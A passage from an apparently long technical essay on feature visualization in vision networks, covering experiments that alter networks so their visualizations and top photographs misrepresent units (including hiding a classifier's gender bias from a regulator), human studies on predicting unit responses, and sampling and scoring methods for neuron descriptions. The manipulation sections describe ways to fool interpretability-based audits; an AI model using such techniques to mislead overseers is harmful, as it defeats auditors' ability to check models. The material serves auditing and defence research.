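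As a side effect, the manipulation raised the direction's score for detecting real penguins from 0.50 to 0.62. The direction had begun to respond slightly to what its visualization showed.

### The answer that a circular test gives

Suppose someone has altered a fur detector so that its visualization is an arc. The table uses invented activations to compare the altered detector with a genuine curve detector.

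| Test images | Genuine curve detector | Altered fur detector |
|---|---|---|
| Its visualization, an arc | 40 | 40 |
| The same arc turned by 30° | 15 | 15 |
| The same arc turned by 90° | 1 | 1 |
| Photographs of curved edges, average | 9 | 0.5 |
| Photographs of fur, average | 0.5 | 9 |

In the first three rows, both units show a strong response, a clear preferred orientation and a steep fall on either side. These results would make a convincing case that either unit detects curves, which is wrong for the fur detector. Because the units give identical results in these rows, the test provides no evidence about which one a researcher has. A researcher who gave manipulation a 2% chance beforehand should still give it 2% afterwards. The responses to photographs in the last two rows clearly distinguish the units.

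Repeating the search does little to reveal manipulation. Bareeva and colleagues ran it 100 times from different random starts on the altered "wolf spider" unit, and the results varied very little in how closely they resembled the Dalmatian. Geirhos and colleagues started searches from a photograph instead of noise, and the units of their altered layer still produced nearly identical pictures. A search can therefore give consistent results even when the picture doesn't reflect the unit's normal behaviour.

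Independent stimuli can also reveal the error. If the altered unit responds as weakly to a drawn arc as to a photograph of a curve, that contradicts the visualization. But a plain drawing, like a visualization, isn't a photograph, and the experiments on altered networks measured behaviour only on photographs. If a unit responds differently to drawings and photographs, its responses to photographs are the better guide to what it does in use.

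### Top photographs can mislead too

As a simple defence, Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at the photographs that activate the unit most. Their manipulation is designed to preserve the unit's responses to photographs, so these photographs should still show what it detects. To test this, they compared the top 100 photographs before and after the manipulation. About 91 stayed in the list for the rifle direction and about 72 for the "wolf spider" unit. The number of photographs in both lists divided by the number in at least one was 0.84 and 0.56, respectively.

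No penguins appeared in the rifle direction's top 100. For the "wolf spider" unit, the single most activating photograph was a Dalmatian. Someone who looked only at that photograph would have thought it confirmed the false visualization, but the top nine as a whole still pointed to spiders. An auditor normally has no list of top photographs from before the manipulation, so the useful check is to compare the visualization with many photographs. Bareeva and colleagues add that their defence needs labelled test data and may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of image.

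The defence also assumes that nobody has interfered with the top photographs. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) replaced the top photographs for the channels of a layer in AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, and the network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. In another experiment, they moved photographs of goldfish to the top for many channels at once. The visualizations hardly changed, so one channel's visualization suggested cats while most of its top photographs showed goldfish.

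Those goldfish do activate the altered channel most strongly. They mislead only someone who assumes that the channel's other responses follow the same pattern. Nanfack and colleagues compared the order of activations before and after the change using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average was 0.654, which means that about 83% of pairs of photographs kept their order. Much of the channels' earlier behaviour remained below the top of the list, where researchers could find it by sampling photographs from the whole range of activations.

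In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) changed both a unit's visualization and the photographs that most activate it, while reducing the network's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Agreement between the two therefore does not prove that either represents what a unit usually does.

The strength of this evidence about visualizations depends on the layer. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, $\tau$ was 0.746, so about 87% of pairs kept their order and the new visualizations hid largely unchanged behaviour. In the fourth layer, $\tau$ was −0.276, and only about 36% of pairs kept their order. The channels themselves had changed in that layer, so a new visualization might have been accurate. Bareeva and colleagues raise this concern about the method in general.

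The small loss of accuracy is weak evidence about whether a single unit has changed, because switching off a whole channel in the 2023 experiments lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

A researcher might also look at which earlier channels feed the suspicious one. These connections stayed largely intact when Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky changed the pictures, but a second manipulation aimed at the connections changed them too. Geirhos and colleagues think any particular manipulation is easy to detect once people know about it, but so many are possible that a network that passes every known check may still have been manipulated in a new way.

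### If nobody manipulates most networks

Almost nobody tampers with the networks that researchers study. Geirhos and colleagues accept that most developers have good intentions, and say they don't know whether anyone will ever manipulate visualizations to deceive an auditor. When researchers trained the network themselves, the chance of deliberate manipulation is close to zero, and these experiments are no reason to think it is higher.

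The experiments matter to those researchers because the manipulations barely reduce a network's accuracy on photographs. An ImageNet classifier is trained on photographs, and this training does not directly constrain how its units respond to optimized images. Two networks can therefore do equally well on photographs and have completely different visualizations, so high accuracy is not evidence that a network's visualizations are faithful.

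Like the theorems, the experiments show only what is possible. The researchers deliberately searched for misleading weights, which ordinary training does not do. Evidence about how often the two responses differ has to come from unaltered networks, such as the InceptionV1 that failed the layer-by-layer check.

The demonstrations rule out a common argument that a clear, stable visualization from an accurate network must show what the unit normally detects. The altered networks were accurate and their visualizations were clear and stable, but the visualizations did not show what the units normally detected.

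### Consequences for an outside auditor

An outside auditor can't assume good intentions, because the company that supplies the network may want to hide something. Nguyen and colleagues suggested in 2019 that feature visualization should become part of the standard testing of AI applications, but Geirhos and colleagues conclude that it isn't reliable for audits by a third party that did not train the model.

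Top photographs can be manipulated in the same way. In their 2023 study, Nanfack and colleagues imagined a developer who wants to hide a model's bias from a regulator. They altered 200 AlexNet units that responded to people so that the units' top photographs showed a better balance of men and women. The network stayed biased. For the class "baseball player", the gap between its recognition rates for men and women fell only from 76.9 to 73.1 percentage points.

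An auditor could respond by running a large, varied set of photographs through the network and recording the activations of the units being checked. This needs access to the network's internals, as feature visualization does, but much less computation. Running 50,000 photographs takes 50,000 forward passes and gives every unit's activation for each photograph. Making 512-step visualizations of 1,000 units takes 512,000 forward passes, each followed by a gradient calculation.

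Auditors should use their own photographs, because images from someone else may have been altered. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) altered less than 10% of the test images and changed the descriptions that automatic methods gave to more than 80% of neurons.

Few outside auditors can run either kind of test on hidden units. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to the internals of leading AI systems as "currently highly limited", and auditors often see only a model's outputs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) suggests that an auditor could ask for more data or computing power if a company refuses access to internals.

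An auditor with photographs labelled by gender could have measured the biased AlexNet's 73-point gap from its predictions alone.

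## Whether visualizations help people predict a unit's response

A visualization may help people learn what a unit responds to even if it is a poor test input. Researchers measure this by showing people images that explain a unit, called reference images, and asking which of two new images, called query images, activates the unit more. The search that produced the visualization didn't use people's answers, so it doesn't guarantee that they will answer correctly.

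### One trial

Borowski and colleagues introduced this task for hidden channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. For a channel such as the curve detector 3b:379, one side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate it, and the other shows nine that activate it least. In the natural condition, all 18 are photographs, so the strong set might consist mostly of clocks. In the synthetic condition, all 18 are optimized images, with the weak set optimized to minimize the channel's activation.

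Two photographs appear in the middle, whichever kind of reference the participant has. One is among the 20 that activate the channel least in ImageNet's validation set of 50,000, and the other ranks between 91st and 110th from the top. The participant chooses a photograph by clicking a number from 1 to 3 under it, which also records how confident they are. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The screen then shows the right answer. Participants don't need to know anything about networks, and lay people heard only that the strong set contained a computer program's "favorite images".

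### Photographs were better references

In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks answered questions about 45 channels. In the second, 23 people, including ten experts, answered questions about 80 channels. The second experiment also varied the number of references and whether people saw the weak set. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

| Experiment | References | Visualizations | Photographs |
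|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strong, nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second | Nine strong, nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second | One strong | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

The abstract gives 65% for a single visualization. People in the first experiment were close to chance without any references, so the visualizations helped. This is consistent with the theorems described earlier.

The gap between 82% and 92% is larger than it looks, because guessing alone earns 50%. If people know the answer in a share $k$ of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy is

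$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2p - 1.$$

By this rough model, people knew the answer in 64% of trials with visualizations and 84% of trials with photographs. In the second experiment, the figures were 44% and 82%.

People also did better with photographs in the other two layouts of the second experiment, which showed either nine strong images alone or one strong image with one weak one. Adding reference images tended to help with both photographs and visualizations, but more with photographs. In the first experiment, when people answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often sure of their answer.

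Borowski and colleagues expected experts to do better than lay people, but found no significant difference ($p = 0.44$). They also checked whether published visualizations give too favourable an impression because researchers choose the clearest ones. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were hand-picked for interpretability, and people did slightly better on these than on random channels. The difference was not significant for visualizations ($p = 0.18$) or photographs ($p = 0.59$) separately, but it was when the two conditions were combined ($p = 0.035$). With only ten participants, the separate tests could easily have missed a modest effect, so hand-picking may matter a little.

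The averages don't show that the more helpful kind of image varied by channel. For one channel, four of the ten people were right with visualizations and nine with photographs, while for another the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per channel is very few, but this variation is a reason to look at both kinds of image when studying a single unit.

A correct answer also doesn't show that someone could say what the channel detects. Before the main task, participants rated how intuitively visualizations explained a set of strongly activating photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings varied widely and averaged near the middle of the scale. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised that participants had found the right photograph, and that they don't know how participants did it.

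### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is hidden

Olah and colleagues argued that visualizations separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely correlates with its response. The task above barely tests this claim, because if the references show dogs and one query shows a dog, a person will choose that query whether the unit responds to eyes, fur or the whole head.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test whether visualizations help people predict a unit's response. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each of two copies with a flat colour. The square sat where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants saw nine reference images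 that strongly activate the unit, then chose the copy they thought activated it more. Someone who had learned from the references that the unit responds to a dog's eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

The experiment covered 18 channels of InceptionV1, from nine layers and two kinds of branch. Of the 323 crowdworkers recruited, 50 took part in each of five conditions. The two lead authors also answered every question, as experts.

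| References | Crowdworkers | Lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| Nine visualizations | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Nine photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Five photographs and four visualizations | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| Photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

The abstract gives an accuracy of 68% with visualizations. All four kinds of reference raised crowdworkers' accuracy by 6 or 7 percentage points, with no significant differences among them. Even without references, people beat chance, probably because simple rules work fairly well. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible would be right 63% of the time, as would always choosing the copy whose square hides the area with less contrast. People with visualizations therefore scored about 4 points higher than a rule that ignores the unit.

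If the causal claim is right, visualizations should help people predict a unit's response better than photographs do, because photographs mix the causes of the response with things that accompany them. Visualizations didn't help more, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that people can identify the cause in a visualization and then recognize it in a photograph better than if they had studied other photographs.

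The experiment could have missed a small advantage, given margins of 3 or 4 points. The task was also hard for reasons unrelated to the references. A fixed square may cover only part of what matters, and in some trials the two copies differed little in activation. People tended to do better when the difference was larger. Even the people who designed the task never averaged more than 73%.

People who saw visualizations also agreed with each other less than people who saw photographs or no references. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. It averaged 0.14 between people with visualizations, 0.33 between people with photographs, and 0.28 between people with no references. Perhaps people without references relied on the same simple rules, while those with visualizations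 interpreted them differently.

Newer visualizations do better on a version of this task. Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people and gave them MACO images, images made with Olah and colleagues' method, or no visualizations. The questions covered 19 classes and three networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that, among 174 participants, those with MACO images had significantly higher odds of answering correctly than those with the older images. But nobody in the study had photographs as references, so it doesn't show that MACO images help as much as photographs. Görgün and colleagues report that people found VITAL's images easier to understand than those of earlier methods.

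### Other networks and less extreme photographs

All of Borowski and colleagues' results came from InceptionV1, a network from 2014 that many researchers consider unusually interpretable. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the original task on 767 units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks, and about 30 people judged each unit.

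With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Networks that were newer, larger or trained on more data were no easier. Photographs helped more than visualizations in all seven networks tested with both. The other two were vision transformers, for which the researchers had no visualization method they trusted. Visualizations of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples helped people significantly more than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the earlier finding that visualizations and photographs produce more similar activations in the adversarially trained network. Even for that network, photographs were still much more useful.

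A failure to find images that strongly activate the unit can't explain these results. Each visualization took at least 2,500 optimization steps, and the diversity setting was chosen separately for each unit so that the final images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether a visualization had helped them. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all of the networks when people saw photographs, but for at most two when they saw visualizations. A researcher's confidence about what a visualization shows is therefore not reliable evidence that the interpretation is correct.

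So far, the queries had come from the extreme ends of each unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the experiment on two networks with less extreme queries and the same references. With queries from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell close to chance with visualizations. Accuracy with photographs dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers didn't test visualizations at those percentiles because people were already doing so badly.

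The 99th percentile is still far from typical. Only about 12,800 of the roughly 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set activate the unit more strongly than one at that percentile. The 82% that Borowski and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence about moderate activations, and they warn that it may not carry over to less extreme queries. People also don't necessarily understand a unit better in general because it has a high score on the easy task, since how far a unit's score fell on the harder tasks had little to do with its score on the easy one.

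The harder task might be unfair, because photographs at the 95th percentile could be of a different kind from those at the top. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reply that the distribution of activations has a single smooth peak, which suggests that there is no separate group. This is weak evidence, because the distribution can also have a single peak when a polysemantic unit responds to cats and cars with overlapping ranges of activation. But if the photographs do differ in kind, the strongest images don't represent what the unit does at lower activations, which limits what people can learn from those images.

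*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested predictions across a wider range. Its 21 participants looked at five images that strongly activated a unit, with scores showing where it responded. They then predicted whether the unit's response would be low, medium or high for 16 patches in each of ten new images. Half of the new images were random, so participants had to judge where the unit would stay inactive as well as where it would respond. Participants took 25 minutes on average to cover two units.

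### Right answers by elimination

People can also choose correctly without knowing what activates a unit. If the weak references are all pictures of corn and one query shows corn, the other query must be the answer. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants said they used this strategy.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do by elimination alone. They reused trials from two of the networks in the 2023 study, but replaced the strong references with photographs ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to. People were right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 (62 people) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 people), compared with the 50% expected if they needed the strong references.

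Correcting for the baselines changes how the networks compare. People originally scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines of 60% and 53.6% leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26.4 for ViT-B/32, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. The reversal depends on how one corrects the scores. As a share of the largest possible gain over the baseline, the results are nearly equal, at 57.5% for ResNet-50 (23 of 40 points) and 56.9% for ViT-B/32 (26.4 of 46.4). Under either correction, the original 3-point lead is not evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to understand.

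Elimination explains at most part of the advantage of photographs over visualizations, because people still did better with photographs in the layouts of Borowski and colleagues' second experiment that had no weak references. In the layouts that did have them, elimination may have widened the gap if weak photographs are easier to interpret than weak optimized images.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with tasks that people can't solve by elimination. One group clicked on the place in a new photograph where they thought the unit responded most, and another described in words what the unit detects. In total, 377 people passed the quality checks. The units were directions found by sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers.

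A click's score depends on a heatmap of which parts of the photograph matter to the unit. A click on a spot with the heatmap's average value scores 0.5, and a click on its peak scores 1. Suppose the average value is at the 60th percentile of the pixels and someone clicks on a spot at the 90th. The click scores

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{0.9 - 0.6}{1 - 0.6} = 0.875.$$

Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks on this heatmap would average 0.45. The difference grows when a few small areas dominate the heatmap, because most pixels are then below the average.

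The median score ranged from 0.71 for DINOv2 to 0.86 for ViT-B, an ordinary classifier. People were nevertheless most confident when describing DINOv2's features, so confidence was again misleading. Everyone saw a MACO visualization, nine photographs and their heatmaps together, so the study doesn't show how much the visualization contributed. Repeating the study without the visualization would show this.

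### Replacing people with a similarity measure

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore automated the task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, using DreamSim, a model trained to estimate how similar two images look to people.

Write $E^+$ for the strong references, $E^-$ for the weak ones, and $s(q, E)$ for the average similarity between a query $q$ and a set of references. For each query, the program computes how much more it resembles the strong set than the weak set:

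$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

It then compares the strong query $q^+$ with the weak query $q^-$:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and the constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly that probability moves away from one half. The researchers set $\alpha$ using 5% of the units that people had judged. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

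Suppose the strong query has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong set and 0.3 to the weak set, while the weak query has a similarity of 0.35 to the strong set and 0.45 to the weak set. Then $\Delta$ is 0.3 for the strong query and −0.1 for the weak one. With $\alpha = 5$, the program gives the right answer a probability of $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88.

The scores correlated closely with people's results, at 0.80 across units and 0.98 across network averages. Random variation in people's answers would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82 across units. The researchers then used the score to pick the 42 untested units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two networks, and tested 236 new people on them. The predicted order held, with a correlation of 0.85. These results come from tests with photographs as references. With visualizations instead, the correlation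 across network averages was still 0.95, without any retuning.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower.

DreamSim uses only the images in each trial, without any hypothesis about what the unit detects or any way to distinguish a cause from a correlate. Yet it predicts which units people find easy almost as well as is possible given the noise in their answers. This suggests that the task largely measures how similar the images that most strongly activate a unit look, although people might arrive at the same answers in another way. An untrained ResNet-50 also scored above chance, and its units seemed to respond mainly to colour. A high score is therefore not evidence that a unit has learned a meaningful concept.

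*Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies the score more widely, including to 168 neurons recorded in the inferior temporal cortex and to three language models. For words, the researchers needed a different similarity measure, which they took from GPT-2 small to avoid circularity. This avoids circularity for two of the language models, but the third was GPT-2 small itself, so the network under test also supplied the similarity measure.

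### Do photographs have an unfair advantage?

The queries in the original task are photographs, so photographs may be better references just because they look more like the queries. Borowski and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Suppose the strong references for 3b:379 are clocks and the strong query is another clock. A person can match the clocks and be right without noticing a curve. A person with visualizations has to work out that a coloured arc with small lines sticking out of it corresponds to the rim of a clock, and so may do worse even if they understand the unit better.

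They reply that natural images are the right queries because people mainly want explanations of how units behave on natural images. They add that advocates of visualizations had presented the freedom to depart from natural images as a strength, because it should let visualizations show more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, that precision should also help people predict a unit's response to photographs, but visualizations helped less than other photographs did.

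I think the reply is right that anyone who wants to predict which photographs will strongly activate a unit should look at photographs that already do. But it doesn't show that photographs give people a better idea of *why* the unit responds, because the person who matched clocks would get every prediction right with the wrong explanation.

The occlusion task removes much of this shortcut, because both queries are copies of the same photograph and contain the same clock. Photographs no longer gave crowdworkers an advantage on this task, as we would expect if the objection were right. This result isn't conclusive, because every kind of reference gave similar results on that harder task, and the two authors did somewhat better with photographs. DreamSim's success also supports the objection, because it shows how useful visual resemblance can be for predicting a unit's response.

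Still, the objection doesn't support the causal claim for visualizations, because people only did equally well with the two kinds of reference once most of the shortcut was removed. A more direct test would use queries that distinguish between the explanations, such as a square clock and a pipe bent at the angle that 3b:379 prefers. Someone who thinks the unit detects clocks would choose the clock, and someone who thinks it detects curves would choose the pipe.

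### Informing a person and testing a unit

These experiments measure whether an image helps a person predict a unit's response. It is a separate question whether the unit's response to that image is a fair test, because an image can meet either standard without meeting the other.

| Image | Does it tell a person much about the unit? | Is the unit's response to it a fair test? |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's own visualization | Somewhat, for predicting extreme activations | No, because the search maximized that response |
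| The photographs that activate it most | More, for the same task | No, because the researcher chose them for that response |
| A photograph chosen at random | Very little | Yes |
| A drawn arc | Little, until someone measures the response | Yes, for the claim that the unit detects curves |

The 82% accuracy with visualizations therefore doesn't justify testing a unit by feeding its own visualization back to it. The 92% accuracy with photographs doesn't make the unit's top photographs a fair test either. A researcher who concludes from nine photographs of clocks that a unit detects round objects needs other photographs to check that conclusion.

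Poor human performance doesn't show that something is wrong with the unit. A unit may respond consistently to a texture that people can't name or easily notice. People would then predict its response poorly with any reference images, but measuring its responses to suitable test images could still show what it responds to.

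## Testing a unit on natural images

To use photographs to test a hypothesis about a unit, a researcher needs ones that weren't chosen for activating the unit strongly, and someone to label them without knowing how the unit responded.

### The procedure

1. Split the collection of photographs into two parts at random.
2. Use the first part to form a hypothesis about the unit. Top photographs, visualizations and guesswork are all allowed here. Write the hypothesis down precisely enough for a stranger to apply it, for example by stating how much of a curve counts and at which orientations.
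3. Run the second part through the network and sort its photographs into bins by activation. Draw the same number at random from every bin, including the bin where the unit is inactive.
4. Shuffle the drawn photographs and have someone label them without seeing the activations.
5. Multiply each label by the number of photographs it stands for, then compute how often the unit fires and for what.

The third step is included because strong activations are rare. If 1% of photographs activate a unit strongly, a random sample of 300 will contain about three. The fifth step corrects for deliberately oversampling these photographs.

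### Precision and recall when strong activations are rare

Suppose the second part holds 10,000 photographs, and the hypothesis is that the unit detects curves. A researcher labels 100 photographs from each of three bins:

| Activation | Photographs in the bin | Curves among the 100 labelled | Photographs per label | Estimated curves in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,900 | 2 | 89 | 178 |
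| Weak | 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Strong | 100 | 95 | 1 | 95 |

Precision is the share of photographs activating the unit that contain a curve, and recall is the share of photographs with a curve that activate the unit. This unit activates for 1,100 photographs, of which an estimated 395 contain a curve, so its precision is 36%. The whole collection has an estimated 573 photographs with curves, so the unit's recall is 69%.

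If only strong activations count as firing, precision rises to 95% and recall drops to 17%. Both pairs of figures are correct. The first precision figure mostly describes the weak bin, because strong activations are so rare that they hardly affect it.

Leaving out the fifth step makes the unit look much better than it is, because strong activations make up a third of the labels but only 1% of the collection. In the raw labels, 125 of the 200 photographs that activate the unit contain a curve (63%), and 125 of the 127 photographs with a curve activate the unit (98%).

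Recall is also very sensitive to labelling errors, because each label in the inactive bin stands for 89 photographs. If the two "curves" in that bin were mistakes, correcting those two labels out of 300 would raise recall from 69% to 100%.

A third measure counts each photograph in proportion to its activation, with negative activations set to zero. If $C$ is the set of photographs with a curve, the share of the unit's total activation that comes from them is

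$$\frac{\sum_{i \in C} f(x_i)}{\sum_i f(x_i)}.$$

Suppose activations average 10 in the weak bin and 80 in the strong one, whether or not the photograph contains a curve. The unit's total activation is 10,000 + 8,000 = 18,000, and photographs with curves account for 3,000 + 7,600 = 10,600 of it, or 59%. The inactive bin adds nothing to either sum, so labelling errors there no longer affect the result. For the same reason, this measure can't detect curves that the unit misses.

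### The labelled photographs for 3b:379

"Curve Detectors" followed much of this procedure, using photographs to test a hypothesis that came from the unit's visualization. The study drew a fixed number of images from each band of 100 activation points, and one author labelled more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the activations. The labels sorted the images into four groups: curves at roughly the orientation in the visualization, imperfect curves (too flat, broken by an angle or slightly turned), images without a curve, and curves turned by more than 45°.

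The unit fires in about 11% of cases. Before the network sets negative values to zero, the average activation is about −200, and positive activations become exponentially less frequent as they increase. The labels separated cleanly by activation: strong activations came from curves, weak ones often came from imperfect curves, and the most negative ones came from curves facing the wrong way. The response to curves facing the wrong way could not have been learned from the top nine photographs.

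The result looked worse when the authors weighted the labels by how common each level of activation is. Most of the images labelled as curves then came from levels where the unit fired weakly or not at all, because those levels contain far more images. The authors attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves. They did not publish a precision-recall curve because labelling errors might have dominated the recall.

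They relied instead on the share of expected activation, the third measure above. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of it. They found this consistent with a real curve detector, with the rest coming from labelling errors or from noisy images that make the unit misfire.

It is unclear how much of the other 45% is labelling error. After hundreds of curves, the labeller had begun to see afterimages and couldn't tell whether faint curves were real. The researchers therefore re-examined activating images that the labeller hadn't classed as curves. They traced each activation back to the layer below and visualized the units responsible. Many of the visualizations contained subtle curves, and the researchers suggest that 3b:379 detects such curves better than a person does.

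That may be right, but the second look has two weaknesses. First, it covered only images where the labels counted against the hypothesis. A similar search of the inactive images might have found faint curves that the unit missed. Second, the layer below contains curve detectors that feed into 3b:379, so a picture of whichever units excited it is likely to contain curved strokes even if the photograph has no curve. A second person who labelled both active and inactive images without seeing activations or visualizations would give a better estimate of the error.

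### Photographs chosen for their response

The photographs that activate a unit most are selected for high activation, just as its visualization is, so they can't also be used to test a hypothesis drawn from them.

The network's responses contain no noise, but there are so many possible descriptions that some will fit nine photographs by accident. Suppose a researcher could think of 1,000 properties, each present in half of all photographs and unrelated to the unit. The probability that all nine top photographs share a given property is $1/2^9$, or 1 in 512, so about two of the thousand will seem to explain the unit. Checking those two against nine new photographs would almost certainly rule both out.

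People find patterns in random material. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, and one of them found a pattern in another 11. Anyone who looks for patterns in a unit's top examples should mix in random sets to measure how often they find patterns in those too.

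Testing on held-out images removes the circularity. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, recommend evaluating a description on different images from those used to write it. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) does this for a model that takes images and text as input. A language model describes each feature from at most five top samples, and the researchers then test the description on held-out positive samples and random negative ones.

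The held-out photographs that activate the unit most are still selected by activation. They are a fair test of the claim that the strongest activations come from clocks, but they can't show what causes weak activations or how many clocks leave the unit inactive.

A related problem is that the image that activates an output unit most can belong to a different class. Bykov and colleagues give the example of ResNet18's "Siberian husky" output, which a "dogsled" photograph activates most because several dogs in one picture raise the activation further. The block sampling in their natural-image distance reduces this problem by taking the top image from each block of $d$ images.

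ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class. Suppose all 50 dogsleds activated the husky unit more than any husky did. The top nine photographs would then all be dogsleds. If the photographs were instead split at random into 250 blocks of 200, the 50 dogsleds would land in about 45 blocks, and the other 205 blocks would each contribute a photograph of something else.

Larger blocks give a more extreme sample. The top image of a random block of $d$ images lies on average at the $d/(d+1)$ point of the ranking, which is the 99.5th percentile for blocks of 200. Blocks of one image give an ordinary random sample, and a single block containing the whole dataset gives only its top image. The blocks should be random, so photographs stored by class should be shuffled first. Block sampling makes the top examples more varied, but testing a hypothesis about the unit still requires images from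 the rest of the activation range.

Taking every photograph above a threshold has the opposite bias, because a grid of "strongly activating" images chosen this way mostly shows the weakest ones that qualified. Zhou and colleagues show that most such images can lie just above the cutoff, so a slightly different cutoff would change much of the selection. If a unit's positive activations fall off exponentially with an average of 100, 63% of the photographs above any threshold exceed it by less than 100.

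*Circuit Insights* (2025) makes a similar point about units with several meanings in language models. The meaning that ends up in a unit's description depends largely on which one happens to appear among the top examples. The paper's remedy is to sample the whole range of activations, then group the samples by the internal pathway that produced each activation.

### Scoring a written description

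Precision and recall each fail to detect one kind of error. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit in their example responds only to the dogs and the cat. Overlap is the number of pictures that both match the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either.

| Description | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
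|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the right description is "pet", the broader "animal" scores just as well on precision, and the narrower "dog" and "cat" score just as well on recall. (Their paper swaps the two names because it treats the description as predicting the unit.) The most common kind of evaluation, asking people whether a description fits the top photographs, measures only precision.

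They turned this into two checks on the measures themselves. Starting from a correct description of a unit, they deleted half of its labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. Separately, they added random labels until there were twice as many, as if it were too broad. A good measure should drop in both cases. The table shows how often it did, averaged over units from vision and language models:

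| Measure | Score fell with half the labels deleted | Score fell with twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between labels and activations | 99% | 100% |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 94% | 100% |
| Overlap | 94% | 100% |
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 100% |
| Chance that a matching image activates the unit more than another image does | 53% | 100% |
| Correlation on top images plus random ones | 88% | 60% |

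Only five of the 18 measures tested passed: the first three in the table, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Passing the checks is necessary for a good measure but not sufficient. Cosine similarity also has the flaw of being very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

The failure in the last row comes from the choice of images. Many evaluations take half their images from the top of the ranking and half at random, which saves labelling. Suppose a unit fires for all 100 dogs among 10,000 photographs and for nothing else, while another 1,000 photographs show other animals. F1 is

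$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts photographs that match the description and activate the unit, $FP$ those that only match, and $FN$ those that only activate. Over the whole collection, the description "animal" scores $200/1{,}200 = 0.17$. In a sample of 50 activating photographs and 50 random inactive ones, only about five of the inactive ones show an animal, so "animal" scores $100/105 = 0.95$. "Dog" scores 1 in both cases. The mixed sample has nearly erased the difference between a correct description and a far too broad one, even though F1 itself passes the checks.

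The case in the second-to-last row affects measurements on generated pictures, such as the CoSy benchmark that Zaigrajew and colleagues used to score LINE's labels. If a unit detects all cats, pictures of black cats will score about as well as pictures of cats in general, so the benchmark doesn't reveal that "black cat" is too narrow. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports both this kind of score and a correlation on real images. The correlation is a stricter test because it also falls when the unit responds to photographs that the description doesn't cover.

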